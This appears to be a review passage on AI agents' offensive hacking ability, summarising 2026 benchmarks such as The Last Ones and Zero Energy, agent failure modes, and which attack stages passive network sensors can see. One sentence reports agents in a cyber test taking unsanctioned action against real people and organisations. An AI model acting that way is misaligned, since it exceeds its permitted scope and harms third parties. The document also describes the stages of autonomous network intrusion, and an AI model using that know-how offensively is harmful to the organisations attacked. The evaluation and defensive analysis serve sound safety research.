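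Rodriguez and colleagues link avoiding detection mainly to the two cheapest phases, Installation and Command and Control. By their argument, the model's best result, which was in avoiding detection, mattered little for the cost of an attack. Malware development mattered more because it belongs to Weaponization, which costs more.

The scores are now out of date, but the cost argument doesn't depend on them. Its weakness is that the experts estimated the cost of repeating known attacks, for which someone had already chosen the target and found a route. The kill chain also puts nearly everything that happens inside the network into one phase, so the estimates don't show whether lateral movement or exfiltration costs more.

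### Reconnaissance and Initial Access

If an agent overlooks a flaw, a test of the whole attack can't show whether the agent could have exploited it. In *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested finding flaws and exploiting them separately. They ran five open-source hacking agents, all using Gemini 3 Pro, on 50 web targets with publicly known flaws. When an agent failed to identify the flaw, the researchers named it and let the agent continue.

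Without further help, the agents identified 48–58% of the flaws and exploited 48–66%. In 51 cases, an agent missed a flaw but exploited it once it knew the flaw's name. An ordinary test would have counted all 51 cases as failed attacks.

In tests by Yu and colleagues, five agents with a library of tested attack examples identified 84–90% of the flaws and exploited 62–90%, and four of the five did worse at exploitation than at identification. The study therefore doesn't show a large deficit in reconnaissance under equal conditions. Yu and colleagues conclude that reconnaissance is the bottleneck, but they compare a success rate of about 50% in finding flaws, from agents without the library, with a rate of up to 90% in exploiting them, from an agent that had it.

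Agents have more trouble finding flaws that lie deep inside an application. In the web part of AgentCyberRange, published in June 2026, Liu and colleagues counted the interactions needed to reach each flaw from the start page. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws two interactions away and 11% of those six away. Agents often stayed on the obvious pages and missed functions that appear only after a user does something else.

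Deep flaws might also be harder to exploit, which would produce the same decline, but the results with hints suggest that most of the difficulty was in finding them. GPT-5.5's average success rate doubled from 16% to 32% when hints identified the pages with flaws, and rose by only one more percentage point when they also gave the type of flaw.

### From the first machine to the next

RangeBench, from August 2026, shows how many attacks stop after the first machine. Its attack paths run through three machines in sequence, with an objective on each. Jiang and colleagues report these results for agents that already knew the vulnerable services and had the necessary logins:

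| Model | Reached the first objective | Reached all three | Share of runs with the first objective that went on to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 75.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 53.0% |

Between a quarter and almost half of the runs that gained a foothold failed later, even though success rates were higher on later machines than on the first. Kimi-K3 compromised the first machine in 74% of runs, the second in 87% of the runs that got that far, and the third in 87% of those that remained. The other three models also had a higher average success rate on each later machine. These rates are higher partly because runs that get past the first machine are more likely to be on easy attack paths. The losses after the foothold look more like ordinary failures adding up across machines than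 a particular difficulty with lateral movement.

Missing information hurt Kimi-K3's performance more after the foothold than before it. With only the entry address and the objective, the agent reached at least one objective in 46% of runs, and a third of those runs finished. With full information, it reached at least one in 74%, and three quarters of those finished. The one-hour limit may have contributed, because an agent that has to explore has less time left for the attack.

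### Discovery and Credential Access inside the network

Liu and colleagues sorted the agents' actions in AgentCyberRange's internal networks into seven categories based loosely on ATT&CK:

- reconnaissance
- exploitation
- credential discovery
- pivoting, which means using a compromised machine to reach parts of the network that were out of reach before
- lateral movement
- privilege escalation
- anti-virus evasion

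Reconnaissance and exploitation took the largest shares for all six systems, while credential discovery and pivoting took smaller but noticeable ones. The agents spent much of their effort on decoys because they often didn't rank machines by the credentials they might hold or by what could be reached through them.

Agents also failed to use information they could already reach. In one network, they broke into the company wiki, the part of an attack that most hacking tests measure, but didn't search it properly for passwords. The wiki led to a login for the code repository, where another application's source code would have revealed the next weakness. None of the six systems completed this path, and neither did PentestGPT V2, an agent designed for penetration testing.

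GPT-5.5 did better in another network. It recovered an administrator's login from a database on the first machine and used it to get into a second segment. There it found a key that gave it full control of another machine, from which it reached a third segment. It didn't reach the end because it couldn't obtain the credentials for one more server. The model could connect findings across machines, but not reliably. The best agents compromised nearly everything in some networks and got no further than the entry point in others.

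### Credentials and lateral movement under closer examination

Two studies from the National Research Council of Canada examine this part of an attack in more detail. Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Adversary*, built two scenarios in a simulated Windows network:

- **Scenario 1** has nine tasks. The agent starts on an ordinary workstation where an administrator is logged in. It has to obtain the administrator's credentials, move to another machine, read a protected file and clean up.
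- **Scenario 2** has ten tasks and more moves that depend on one another. The agent has to recover a password, reuse it on an intermediate machine and then gain control of the server that manages the network's accounts.

The models worked in three planning modes. In the expert-defined mode, a human specialist supplied the list of tasks and the test for each. In the self-scaffolded mode, the model wrote its own list from the objective. In the fully autonomous mode, it had only the objective and whatever it could see from its first machine.

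With the expert's plan, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each completed all nine tasks in scenario 1, but no model completed more than six of the ten in scenario 2. Counts from the other modes are hard to compare because each model wrote its own tasks. Working autonomously in scenario 1, Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of its 20 tasks but never reached the protected file. Opus 4.5, using a plan it had written itself, completed 19 of 20. It failed to obtain the administrator's credentials but found another way in and read the file.

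Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, published in September, used the same scenarios to find out where agents get into difficulty and why. They examined six models: the three above, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and GPT-4o-mini. Their score measures whether a model used unusually many tokens, attempts or minutes on a task compared with the other models. For each of the three quantities, they calculate

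z = (the model's value − the average across models) / the standard deviation across models

and add up the positive values:

score = max(0, z for tokens) + max(0, z for attempts) + max(0, z for time)

Suppose a model is 1.5 standard deviations above average in tokens, 0.5 above in attempts and 1 below in time. Its score is 2.0, because the below-average time isn't subtracted. A model can get a high score on a task it eventually completes, so the score can show difficulty that a success rate doesn't measure.

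A hard task can still score zero if every model needed a huge number of tokens, because none would stand out. The score works only with the expert's plan, since the models must attempt the same tasks. The last three tasks in scenario 2 have no scores because no agent reached them.

The agents' difficulties clustered in tasks that involved credentials and lateral movement, though less so in scenario 2. This pattern matches the failures in AgentCyberRange, but the choice of scenarios made it more likely, since both are lateral-movement attacks that start after Initial Access. The study can't show that these stages are harder than the ones it left out.

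### What the judges found

To find out why agents struggled, Lohrasbi and colleagues gave five language models the complete record of each run, and each model chose one main cause. The table shows the most common choice for the four models with the fullest results (Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.1). The last column counts how often a judge found that the agent did not meaningfully change its approach after a failure.

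| Scenario and mode | Main cause | No meaningful change |
|---|---|---|
| 1, expert-defined | Execution for three models; a tie between execution and planning for one | 5 of 20 |
| 1, self-scaffolded | Planning for all four | 15 of 20 |
| 1, fully autonomous | Planning for two; recovery for one; a tie between planning and the surrounding software for one | 20 of 20 |
| 2, expert-defined | Planning for two; recovery for one; a tie between the two for one | 20 of 20 |
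| 2, self-scaffolded | Execution for three; a tie between execution and planning for one | 20 of 20 |
| 2, fully autonomous | Planning for three; no complete result for Opus 4.5 | 12 of 15 |

In Scenario 1, agents failed mainly at execution when they were given an expert's plan and mainly at planning when they had to make their own. The reverse was true in Scenario 2. Having the expert's list of tasks evidently didn't stop agents from relying on passwords and permissions they had never checked.

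The diagnoses are tentative. For each combination of model, scenario and mode, the researchers chose the run that got furthest, so the table doesn't show how common each problem is. No human expert checked the judges' conclusions, and at least four of the five judges agreed on only 12 of the 23 runs. The 20 judgements in a table row come from five judges assessing the same four runs, so they are much weaker evidence than 20 separate runs. One result is missing because a provider's safety filter blocked a judge from reading the record. The network also had no active defender to shut out an agent that kept retrying.

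The counts of completed tasks are more reliable. A language model judged whether each task was complete, but Mamun and colleagues manually checked all its verdicts for the expert-defined runs.

### Collection and the final stages

Few tests isolate what an agent does after gaining the access it needs. In scenario 1, three models given the expert's plan read the protected file and removed their tools. In scenario 2, no agent reached the equivalent tasks in the expert's plan. Models using Incalmo got files out of dozens of machines, but ordinary programs did the copying.

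Every unmodified system that Huang and colleagues tested in 2025, including GPT-4, failed at intercepting traffic, which also counts as Collection. The agents couldn't react quickly enough to a changing network, and they sometimes captured a readable password without recognising it as one. These models are old, and newer ones that finish whole ranges must get through the final stages of those attacks. But finishing a range doesn't show how well a model would collect or steal data in a network where that was difficult.

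### Four kinds of failure

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest manual classification of failures. Two researchers independently read the records of 200 failed attempts by five hacking agents, which ran on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They attributed 42% of the failures to missing tools, missing knowledge or mistakes in using tools, and the other 58% to poor planning or losing track of the attack.

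The mix of failures depended on the length of the attack. On web challenges that usually took one to three steps, 68% of failures were technical. On GOAD, the practice network with three Active Directory domains, 79% came from problems with planning and keeping track of the attack. Deng and colleagues argue that better tools don't remove these problems, and neither do stronger models alone. With Gemini 3 Flash and an existing agent, they compromised at most two of GOAD's five machines. Yet Happe and Cito's newer version of that agent, Cochise, took over all three domains with the same model in three of five runs. The conditions differed, but the model could evidently do more than the earlier result showed.

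Both this classification and the Canadian diagnoses distinguish failures that look alike in a final score.

**Planning** fails when an agent chooses a poor route or overlooks something the route requires. In 16% of the failures that Deng and colleagues examined, the agent committed too early to one line of attack. In another 12%, it balanced exploring and attacking poorly, for instance by continuing to gather information without ever using it. Agents in the Canadian scenarios repeatedly assumed that the credentials for one domain account would also work for another.

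**Execution** fails when the agent has a sound idea but carries it out wrongly, for example by making a mistake in a command or running it on the wrong machine. Such errors can waste time and tokens even when the agent eventually succeeds. In one Canadian run, an early task took nine attempts, 11 minutes and 53,000 tokens.

Agents sometimes **misread evidence** of what has happened. In the Canadian system, a second copy of the acting model checked each result and sometimes accepted that a program had started as proof that it worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the checker's explanations for caution on a scale from 0 to 1, giving them 0.92 when they reported a failure but only 0.70 when they reported a success. These scores are a model's opinion of the explanations and don't measure how often the verdicts were wrong. An agent can also ignore a correct verdict. In one run, Sonnet 4.5 failed to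 obtain new credentials but continued as if it had privileged access, reusing an old password that didn't work on the new machine.

Forgetting has similar effects, because the agent then acts on incomplete information about the network. Deng and colleagues found forgetting in 18% of failures, typically when an agent discovered a password early and no longer had it when it needed it.

**Recovery** fails when an agent has evidence that something isn't working but carries on regardless. Lohrasbi and colleagues don't count a new tool or a reworded command as recovery if the agent still relies on the assumption that failed. In its autonomous run in scenario 1, Sonnet 4.5 made 15 failed attempts to obtain the administrator's credentials, using about 260,000 tokens. Opus 4.5 got stuck at the same point when it worked from its own plan, but it stopped trying to extract the credentials, tried likely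 passwords on many accounts and reached the file.

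## How far frontier models get through whole networks

In most of the tests so far, agents stalled between their first machine and the goal. During 2026, the strongest models began to reach it. Most of the evidence comes from UK AISI, which has tested a series of models on a network called The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run. It has since built a much better protected network, Zero Energy, and two models have solved that as well.

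### The Last Ones

The network has about 20 machines in four segments. According to The Decoder, the agent starts without login details and has to reach a protected database. It must then get the data out, so a complete run includes Exfiltration, which few other tests cover. McFadyen and colleagues divide the 32 steps into nine milestones. The agent has to steal credentials, move between machines and do some reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. The harness is a simple loop with standard security tools, and it condenses the record of a run when that record gets too long.

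Early in 2026, UK AISI tested seven models on The Last Ones and on Cooling Tower, its industrial network. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. On average, it got six steps further than Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time.

By the end of the month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to finish. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported 2 complete runs out of 10, while UK AISI's update in May gives 3 of 10. This difference of one run means little in such a small sample.

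GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview performed equally well on a range of hacking tests, so two companies reached this level within weeks of each other. Epoch AI recounts that some sceptics cited this, and the lack of any catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release, to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos Preview could do. But UK AISI's April figures for Mythos Preview came from an early version. A newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and became the first model to complete Cooling Tower. UK AISI notes that its estimate of the best models' abilities can change noticeably with a later version of the same model.

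These are the published results for The Last Ones, in order:

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Complete runs | Average progress (of 32 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | April, then May | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | July | None reported | 11 |
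| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |

By August, four publicly released closed models (models that their developers keep on their own computers) had finished the network. The best two finished it in 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 runs. UK AISI and CAISI put the average for the most capable US models at 28.5 steps. If that average is for the best two, their seven unfinished runs averaged 22 steps, about two-thirds of the way through the attack.

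UK AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. AISI did not draw a conclusion about better-defended networks, because The Last Ones has no defensive software and nobody responding to the attack.

The network was also becoming too easy for comparing the best models, as were UK AISI's smaller hacking tasks. In February, the institute had estimated that models' time horizon, the length of the tasks they could complete, was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an estimate of 8 months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. Without a tight token limit, they solved so many of the tasks that UK AISI could no longer calculate their time horizons.

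### An industrial control system

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. The early version of Mythos Preview failed on it in April. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network before it could use any industrial skills, so the failure is little evidence of how good those skills are.

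The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs. Those runs must have included the industrial part, so they are evidence that the model could attack at least one such system. Cooling Tower has fewer steps than The Last Ones (7 versus 32), but its average step was considerably harder for the same model, so the number of steps alone is not a reliable measure of difficulty. If all the steps in a network were equally hard and independent, finishing 3 of 10 runs of Cooling Tower would imply about 84% success on each step, and finishing 6 of 10 runs of The Last Ones would imply about 98%.

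### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Its developer cannot monitor how people use it or withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards. Evaluators therefore want to know how long such models take to catch up with closed ones.

In July, UK AISI published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models for hacking. On the institute's smaller tasks, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind. UK AISI gives the larger gap on whole networks less weight because it has few networks and many small tasks.

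The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment a week later, shortly before Moonshot's announced release date for the weights. The model finished one of its ten runs.

Kimi K3's lag depends on the measure. It finished The Last Ones about three months after Mythos Preview first did, but its average of 17 steps is close to the 16 of Opus 4.6, a model from February, which suggests a gap of about five months. The five-month estimate is better because it uses all ten runs, while the three-month estimate depends on a single success.

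The same assessment tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model has to build an attack on a known flaw in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets the attacker run any code they like, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. Kimi K3 still got through the whole company network in The Last Ones, so a model can evidently do that without being able to build the most advanced exploits, as long as it can find the planted weaknesses and connect them.

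The assessors tested the US models with their safeguards switched off. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

### Zero Energy

UK AISI published its results for Zero Energy on 1 December 2026. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute and the security company SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

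Zero Energy differs from the earlier networks mainly in having no planted path. UK AISI tried to build a secure network and left the models to find out whether it had succeeded. The two networks compare as follows:

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Attack path | 32 planned steps | None planned |
| Protection | Weak, with no defensive software | Endpoint protection, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators |
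| Structure | Four segments | Three separate Active Directory systems: corporate, management and research |
| Goal | Steal data from a database | Gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part |
| People or AI responding to the attack | None | None |

The agents started on an attack machine with a connection to the network but no accounts in it. They received the objective and nothing else. UK AISI tested three models, all from OpenAI:

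| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Both Astra models succeeded in every run except GPT-6 Astra's twelfth, which an infrastructure fault cut short. They now differ only in time and cost, with GPT-6.2 Astra reducing the median time by 64% and the cost by 61%. A dozen runs are too few to rule out occasional failures.

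GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, roughly a third of its median time and cost. Some news coverage contrasted those five hours with the five months that people had spent on the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that people spent those months building the network rather than breaking into it, so the comparison doesn't show how long a human attacker would need.

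GPT-6.2 Astra solved the harder network, and its median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that UK AISI allowed weaker models on The Last Ones.

UK AISI was struck that the Astra models formed hypotheses about how the protected services behaved, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this in its earlier networks. The difference may be partly due to the network itself. The earlier networks had planted weaknesses, which known methods are often enough to exploit, so models had little need to do original research.

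### The conditions of the test

UK AISI tested the models with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, and says the results don't reflect how they perform in public use. According to Constantin, the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. The result therefore shows what the model can do, but someone using the released version would first have to get past its refusals and filters. In the model's system card, a published report on its abilities and risks, OpenAI places it in the company's highest category for cybersecurity.

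The absence of defenders limits the result more. Zero Energy had software that monitored each machine, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or shut the agents out. The median run lasted 15 hours, which would give a company's security team a long time to notice something. The test can't show whether the agents would have stayed hidden.

Other tests give some reason to doubt this. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 52% of evasion tasks, barely more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Zero Energy did little to test evasion.

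A misconfiguration also let the agents reach protected internal services directly, without first having to take over machines at the edge of the network as intended. The agents still had no login details. UK AISI treats this as equivalent to starting with a foothold, which is how its earlier networks began. Zero Energy was also meant to test breaking in from outside, but these runs provide little evidence about that. The next version will test the two starting points separately.

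Zorz lists several smaller conditions from the institute's technical report:

- A Windows feature that isolates stored credentials was off, because it worked badly with the virtual machines. The credentials in the network had less protection than they could have had.
- The machines had security updates only up to some point before September 2026.
- The goal was narrow. An agent that obtained the credentials of the research administrator had solved the network, and did not have to find the valuable research or get it out. In this respect, Zero Energy tests less of an attack than The Last Ones does.
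- The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services for accounts and security.

The small size could have helped the agents because they had less to search, or hindered them because they had fewer ways in, with no employees to deceive and no forgotten old systems to exploit.

The lack of internet access also held the agents back, because they couldn't look anything up or download a missing tool. Restoring access would make a test more realistic but also riskier. Earlier in the year, UK AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute thinks a better harness, a larger budget or human direction could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

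UK AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' skill inside a network like this one, but it is less clearly true of a complete attack on a real company. Correcting the misconfiguration and adding a security team would both make the task harder, and nobody knows how much the success rate would fall.

### What the failure of GPT-5.6 Sol adds

GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same network and failed every time, so the misconfiguration is less of a problem for comparing models than for judging how secure the network was. Even with unintended access, an agent had to defeat the protections inside to solve Zero Energy, and only the Astra models did.

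Luck is unlikely to explain the difference. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts. If it were as good as GPT-6 Astra, then given three failures and 11 successes in total, the chance that Sol would have all the failures and Astra all the successes would be about 1 in 364.

The gap is surprisingly large given how similar the two models looked on smaller tests. Irregular gave both models a set of individual tasks in simulated network attacks, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol on 94%. In finding and exploiting software flaws, they scored 100% and 85%, respectively. From these scores alone, an evaluator would probably have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to solve Zero Energy at least some of the time.

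Because errors compound over a long attack, however, two models can look alike on single tasks and very different in a whole network.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model had trouble with well-protected targets and with coordinating the parts of an attack, and that its performance declined when it had to sustain a line of reasoning over a long task. Zero Energy requires all three abilities, so these weaknesses could plausibly explain the failure, although UK AISI's headline result doesn't show which was decisive. Zero Energy also has no planned path, so there is no ready-made list of steps for measuring how far the agent got.

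GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but UK AISI says it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The Astra models were still much better under these conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, and UK AISI was publishing other tests of GPT-6 Astra by the end of September, so the improvement took less than three months.

The result is compatible with Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra, which found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, because "hardened" has a different meaning there. In Irregular's test, a model has to find new flaws in current, widely used products. Zero Energy combines many products into a carefully protected company network, but with older updates and one protection missing. A model may find a way through such a network even if it can't defeat the best-protected individual products.

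UK AISI has not yet published Zero Energy results for models from other companies, though it plans to test some. Claude and Gemini models are missing because the institute has not tested them so far, so their absence is no evidence that they would fail. The institute also can't say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. The first completion of one network and the first tests of the other are at most seven months apart, but that interval can't be converted into a rate of progress without a common scale for the two networks.

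## Which attack stages are visible in network traffic

Whether a real company would notice an attack like the ones on Zero Energy depends partly on what it monitors. Many companies have passive network sensors, which record some stages of an attack well and others hardly at all.

### What a passive sensor records

A passive network sensor receives copies of traffic from a cable tap or from a switch that duplicates the traffic passing through it. The original traffic continues undisturbed, so the sensor can help raise an alert but can't stop an attack.

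For each connection, the sensor can record the addresses at both ends, the port numbers (which usually indicate the kind of service, such as web or email), the time, the duration and the amount of data sent in each direction. It can also record the content if the connection isn't encrypted.

TLS encrypts the content of most web traffic but usually leaves the server's name readable. Older versions also leave the server's certificate readable, which identifies the server's owner, but the current version encrypts it. Some companies decrypt and inspect their own traffic at a point they control, which a passive sensor alone cannot do.

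The sensor does not record what happens inside the machines. An intruder who already controls a computer can start a program, read a password from memory or delete a log without sending anything across the network.

Which stages are visible also depends on where the sensor is. *Multi-LLM Consensus Framework for Evaluating Banking-Sector NIDS Dataset Coverage of MITRE ATT&CK* (Khanom, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical bank with three sensors: one at the internet gateway, one at the connection to SWIFT (the network through which banks exchange payment messages) and one among the internal databases and payment systems. In MHBench's version of the Equifax network, a sensor at the internet gateway could record the break-in and the data leaving, but only an internal sensor could record the web server connecting to 48 databases.

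Detection software looks for suspicious traffic mainly by comparing it with signatures, which are patterns from known attacks, or by looking for departures from what is normal on that network. In *Network Intrusion Detection*, a survey of such systems, Feng and Sakurai (2025) find that signatures are accurate for known attacks but of little use when encryption hides the pattern. They also note that signatures match isolated events, while each stage of a longer attack may look harmless on its own. For example, an employee's computer might contact a new server, log in and copy some files, as it might on any working day.

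### The network data in ATT&CK

ATT&CK uses the term "data component" for a kind of data in which defenders might find evidence of a technique. The Enterprise part of version 20 has 106 of them, according to MITRE. Three describe network traffic:

- **Network Connection Creation** (DC0082) is the start of a session between two machines. MITRE's *Network Connection Creation* (2021) recommends it for detecting lateral movement, command and control, and exfiltration.
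- **Network Traffic Flow** (DC0078) is a summary of a session. As MITRE's *Network Traffic Flow* (2021) defines it, the summary includes addresses, ports, times and data volume but not the full content.
- **Network Traffic Content** (DC0085) is the traffic itself, including both the technical headers and what they carry. MITRE's *Network Traffic Content* (2021) recommends it for closer inspection and for investigations after an attack.

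Suppose a computer uploads a file to a storage service. The first component shows that the computer contacted the service at 14:02. The second shows that the session lasted 11 minutes and that the computer sent 3 gigabytes. The third contains the file, which is encrypted if the session used TLS.

When MITRE lists a technique under one of these data components, network data can help detect it but may not be enough. Some of the sources listed for new connections are logs on the machines themselves, which can also record which program opened the connection, something a passive network sensor can't do. The flow component's page also lists a detection strategy for Unix Shell (T1059.004), an Execution technique that consists of running commands on a machine. Traffic can support that detection, for instance when a machine contacts an unfamiliar server just after a command runs, but the command itself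 appears only in the machine's own records.

### What each tactic leaves in the traffic

Most of the observations in this table come from the log sources and detection strategies on the three MITRE pages. "Edge" means the boundary between the company's network and the internet.

| Tactic | What defenders can observe in traffic | What encryption hides, or never enters the traffic | Where the evidence lies |
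|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | One source contacting many addresses or ports | Research on public websites | Edge |
| Resource Development | Almost nothing | The attacker's preparations on other systems | Outside the network |
| Initial Access | Attack patterns in web requests; unexpected outbound connections from a server soon afterwards | The content of encrypted requests; whether a valid login is really the employee's | Edge |
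| Execution | Downloads or new connections before or after a program runs | The program and what it does | On the machine |
| Persistence | Later connections that use the lasting access | New accounts, scheduled tasks and changed settings | On the machine |
| Privilege Escalation | Occasionally, an attack on a service on another machine | Changes of permission within a machine | Mostly on the machine |
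| Stealth | Some false identification in unencrypted web requests | Disguised files and programs | Mostly on the machine |
| Defense Impairment | Traffic that a firewall used to block | Security software that the attacker has switched off | On the machine, with some effects at the edge or inside |
| Credential Access | Repeated failed logins; signs of interception; unusual requests for copies of account data | Passwords taken from memory or files; guessing on the attacker's own computer | Inside, and on the machine |
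| Discovery | Internal scans; one machine contacting many shared folders; large directory queries | Commands that look up one machine's own settings | Inside, and on the machine |
| Lateral Movement | New remote sessions between internal machines | What happens in an encrypted session; whether the login is legitimate | Inside |
| Collection | Large transfers from file servers or databases to one machine | Files gathered on the machine where they were stored | Inside, and on the machine |
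| Command and Control | Regular connections to an outside server; unusual name lookups | The instructions and replies | Edge |
| Exfiltration | Much more data leaving than arriving; unfamiliar destinations | What the data contain | Edge |
| Impact | Floods of traffic | Deleted, altered or encrypted files | Edge or inside for floods; otherwise on the machine |

The table covers tactics broadly, but techniques within a tactic, and variants of one technique, can differ greatly in how visible they are. Brute Force, for example, leaves evidence in the traffic only if the attacker tries passwords on the company's own systems.

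### Why some stages suit traffic analysis

Scanning, lateral movement, command and control, exfiltration and network denial of service all require communication between machines. Encryption can hide the content of that communication, but network traffic still shows which machines communicated, when, and how much data they sent.

Scanning stands out because one machine contacts many others in a short time and often gets no answer. MITRE's examples for industrial networks include a source that contacts every address in a segment in order. Few ordinary programs do this, but a company's own security scanner may, so defenders need to know where it runs.

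Lateral movement creates sessions between machines that may never have communicated before. If a receptionist's computer opens remote sessions on three servers, the connections are suspicious even if their contents are encrypted. Administrators use the same services for legitimate work, so defenders need a record of which connections are normal. The sensor also has to be inside the network to see this traffic.

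In command and control, a compromised machine has to receive instructions from the attacker. It may contact the same outside server at regular intervals, which defenders call beaconing. Defenders can see the timing and destination of these connections without reading the instructions. But plenty of legitimate software also checks for updates at regular intervals, so the timing alone is weak evidence of an attack.

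Most office computers receive more data than they send. Exfiltration can reverse this, as when a machine suddenly sends gigabytes to an unfamiliar address. One of MITRE's example thresholds for outbound traffic is the 90th percentile of previous measurements. Used alone, this threshold would flag a lot of harmless activity. Measuring 50 machines hourly produces 1,200 measurements a day, and about 120 of them would exceed the threshold even if nothing about the traffic had changed. Defenders can narrow these down by checking whether the destination is new or whether the machine had just contacted a database.

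A network denial-of-service attack works by overwhelming a target with traffic. Recognising the flood is usually easier than stopping it or finding out who is behind it.

Execution, Persistence and much of Privilege Escalation mostly change things within a machine. For example, an attacker might set up a scheduled task that connects to an outside server a week later. A network sensor would record that connection but not the task that started it. To detect the change itself, defenders need logs of programs, accounts and settings from the machine.

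*MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (Jiang, Meng et al., 2025) reviews 417 papers that use ATT&CK and describes systems that attach its labels to network activity, including RADAR and ACTDetector. RADAR classifies network logs but covers only 13 techniques across six tactics. ACTDetector uses the order of alerts from network sensors to assign them to phases based on 14 tactics. These tactics may not all be directly visible in traffic. Such a system probably has to infer a stage like Persistence from the alerts around it.

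### How much of a bank attack a sensor could reveal

The most detailed count of visible techniques comes from the banking study by Khanom and colleagues, published in August 2026. The team asked how many of bank attackers' techniques would be visible to a passive sensor, and whether public traffic datasets contain examples of them.

The researchers first picked 12 attacker groups and 12 malware families known to target banks, such as Lazarus Group and Carbanak. ATT&CK version 18.1 links these to 210 techniques. Four language models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro) then gave each technique one of three visibility labels, assuming a passive sensor that can't decrypt traffic or see inside machines. The researchers kept a label if at least three models agreed on it. Human experts decided the rest, choosing "partly visible" over "visible" when in doubt.

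| Label | Meaning | Techniques | Share | Example given to the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | The main behaviour leaves evidence in traffic | 21 | 10.0% | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) |
| Partly visible | Detection depends on encryption, on the variant used or on details such as timing and volume | 47 | 22.4% | Remote Desktop Protocol (T1021.001) |
| Not visible | The behaviour stays on the machine or looks like legitimate traffic | 142 | 67.6% | Network Sniffing (T1040) |

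Network Sniffing counts as invisible because an intruder can listen to traffic passing a compromised machine without sending anything. Other techniques in that row create traffic, but a sensor can't tell it from ordinary work. For example, a login with an employee's stolen password looks much like the employee's own.

An attack uses many techniques, and defenders may need to notice only one, so the share of attacks that are invisible can be smaller than the two-thirds of techniques that are. Suppose an attacker used ten techniques picked at random from the 210. The chance that at least one would be in the "visible" group is about 65% (1 − 0.9^10), and the chance that at least one would be visible or partly visible is about 98% (1 − 0.676^10). Real attackers don't pick at random, and evidence in the traffic is no use if nobody recognises it, but the calculation shows why a sensor that covers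 only a minority of techniques can be worth having.

The shares also depend on how ATT&CK divides attacker behaviour. According to *Using Network Telemetry to Detect MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2020), most of the data behind ATT&CK came from machines rather than networks. If this led MITRE to divide activity on machines more finely than activity between them, that alone would raise the share of techniques invisible in network traffic.

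### How far to trust the labels

The labels for the 210 techniques are judgements about what a sensor would record, and nobody tested them with a real sensor. Language models alone judged 189 of the techniques. The other 21 were disputed and went to experts. The models had split two against two on 19 of those.

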